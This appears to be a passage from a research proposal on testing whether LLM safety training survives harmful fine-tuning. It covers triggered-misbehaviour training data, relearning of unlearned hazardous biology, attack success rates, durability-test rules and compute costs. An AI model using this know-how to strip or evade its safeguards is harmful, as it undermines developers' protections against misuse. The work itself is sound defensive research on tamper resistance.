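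Nine versions of the model were trained on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of these documents. Ten million had little effect. With 300 million, the model gave risky advice 26% of the time and behaved badly in 19% of broader tests. With 1.8 billion, the rates rose to 38% and 26%. A separate model trained on another 300 million tokens had rates of 21% and 17%. The two 300-million-token runs used nearly the same recipe and differed by 5 and 2 points, less than the 12- and 7-point increases at 1.8 billion, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

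This is evidence against the idea that more data always helps, but the documents are an imperfect test of it. They are full of examples of misbehaviour, and the researchers suspect that a large number of these examples affects the model more than the rule limiting the misbehaviour to the special mode. Refusal data wouldn't have this problem. The developer also controls the prompts used in the later training, whereas an attacker with the weights would choose their own.

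In the same experiment, some versions were trained on neutral documents about a harmless special mode, such as one in which the model relates every question to baking. These documents still lowered misalignment by an average of 9 points on risky advice and 13 on the broader tests. Documents about unsafe behaviour lowered it by about 32 and 20 points, respectively. Content clearly mattered, but part of the effect didn't depend on it, so the proposed test should include a model given only neutral documents. The method was also inconsistent at 30 billion weights and had mixed results at 550 billion, so findings at 6.9 billion may not hold at other sizes.

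Rosati and colleagues' relearning tests include one small comparison relevant to flatness-seeking training before release. Two models had unlearned hazardous biology by the same method, one of them with sharpness-aware minimisation added. At four of the five learning rates, both models relearned the material, and the flatness-seeking one took 0 to 17 steps longer, which is within the variation between runs. At the lowest rate, neither reached the target in 510 steps. This is discouraging for flatness, although it concerns knowledge rather than refusals.

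*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares adding safe examples to the fine-tuning data with constraining the fine-tuning itself. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on news classification mixed with harmful examples. With 500 safe examples added, the attack success rate on one set of requests was 84.5%. When they instead constrained the model's behaviour on safety-related tokens, the rate was 1.0%, and accuracy on the news task was 3 points lower. Both methods require the developer to control the fine-tuning.

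Guo and colleagues come closest to varying data and optimisation independently, but they varied the optimisation only in the later training. They also used a learning rate four times as high for adapters. Their batches had 20 examples for ordinary training, 10 for ASAM and 32 for adapters, so equal numbers of examples meant different numbers of steps. The proposed test would have to avoid this difference in steps.

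### Rules for a fair durability test

A claim of durability should specify what training the model can withstand. Qi and colleagues compare this to safe ratings. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a model would specify the kinds of fine-tuning, the range of settings and the number of steps.

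Qi and colleagues also distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security, and the two need different summaries. The typical result matters for benign fine-tuning, because the people doing it aren't trying to remove the safeguards, while the fastest removal matters for harmful fine-tuning. An average can also count near-duplicate tests as separate evidence. In the original biosecurity tests of TAR, for example, 20 of the 28 settings fine-tuned the model on the same dataset.

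The test needs a separate learning-rate sweep for each model and each copy, because the most effective rate depends on curvature. With a single shared rate, a model could look durable only because that rate works poorly on it, as TAR did at the lowest rate in Rosati and colleagues' tests.

Each setting also needs several random seeds, because TAR failed in some runs and held in others. Removal became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used library and kept the main settings, so it would be worth repeating some tests with different code. The original six models need several seeds too, because otherwise a lucky pretraining run could be mistaken for an effect of the data.

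The format and wording of the test questions can also change the result. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on hazardous biology in the standard format, no better than guessing. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in a chat format and read the full answers. In the invented-token experiment, O'Brien and colleagues found risky advice in 21% of answers under a plain prompt and 51% when the prompt mentioned a quarantine mode in ordinary words. Neither prompt had produced any before the harmful training. Testers should therefore include prompts that resemble the later training data.

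The proposed test also has to check that the model still works. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without limiting lost ability, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Researchers should report runs that diverge separately from runs in which refusals survive. They should also use more than one measure of harm, because in Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, increases on the main harmfulness measure correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three others.

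People who didn't build the models should run the harmful tests and adapt them to each defence. Qi and colleagues did this with released weights and checked their reimplementations with the original developers, which made it harder to dismiss the failures as testing errors.

### What the experiment would cost

A full training run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 H100-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 processor), or about $35,000 at an assumed price of $1.75 an hour. Six such runs would take 120,000 hours, but sharpness-aware minimisation roughly doubles the compute for three of them, which brings the total for a single seed closer to 180,000 hours, or $315,000. The two models for content and placement would add 40,000 hours, and a model with only neutral documents another 20,000.

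Adding the alignment data late would cost much less, because all six models could share one pretrained checkpoint and differ only in the 50 billion tokens of midtraining, about 9% of the total. Midtraining all six would take roughly 16,000 hours and cost $29,000. Repeating this with five seeds would bring the total to about $143,000.

The durability tests could cost nearly as much. Testing six models and six copies with three kinds of fine-tuning, five learning rates and five seeds would take 900 runs. An undated forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in the biology-filtering study cost about $200. At that rate, 900 full-length runs would cost $180,000, or $18,000 if each run stopped after 1,000 steps. Training each of the six models with five seeds would multiply either figure by five.

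The midtraining version needs less compute but has a serious limitation. Ten per cent of midtraining is 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of all training tokens, so $k$ would still be about 110. This version could test whether curvature predicts durability and whether data has an effect beyond curvature, but not whether alignment becomes durable when alignment data makes up a tenth of all training. It would be sensible to run this version first, with several seeds, and then run full pretraining only at the 0.1% and 10% shares.
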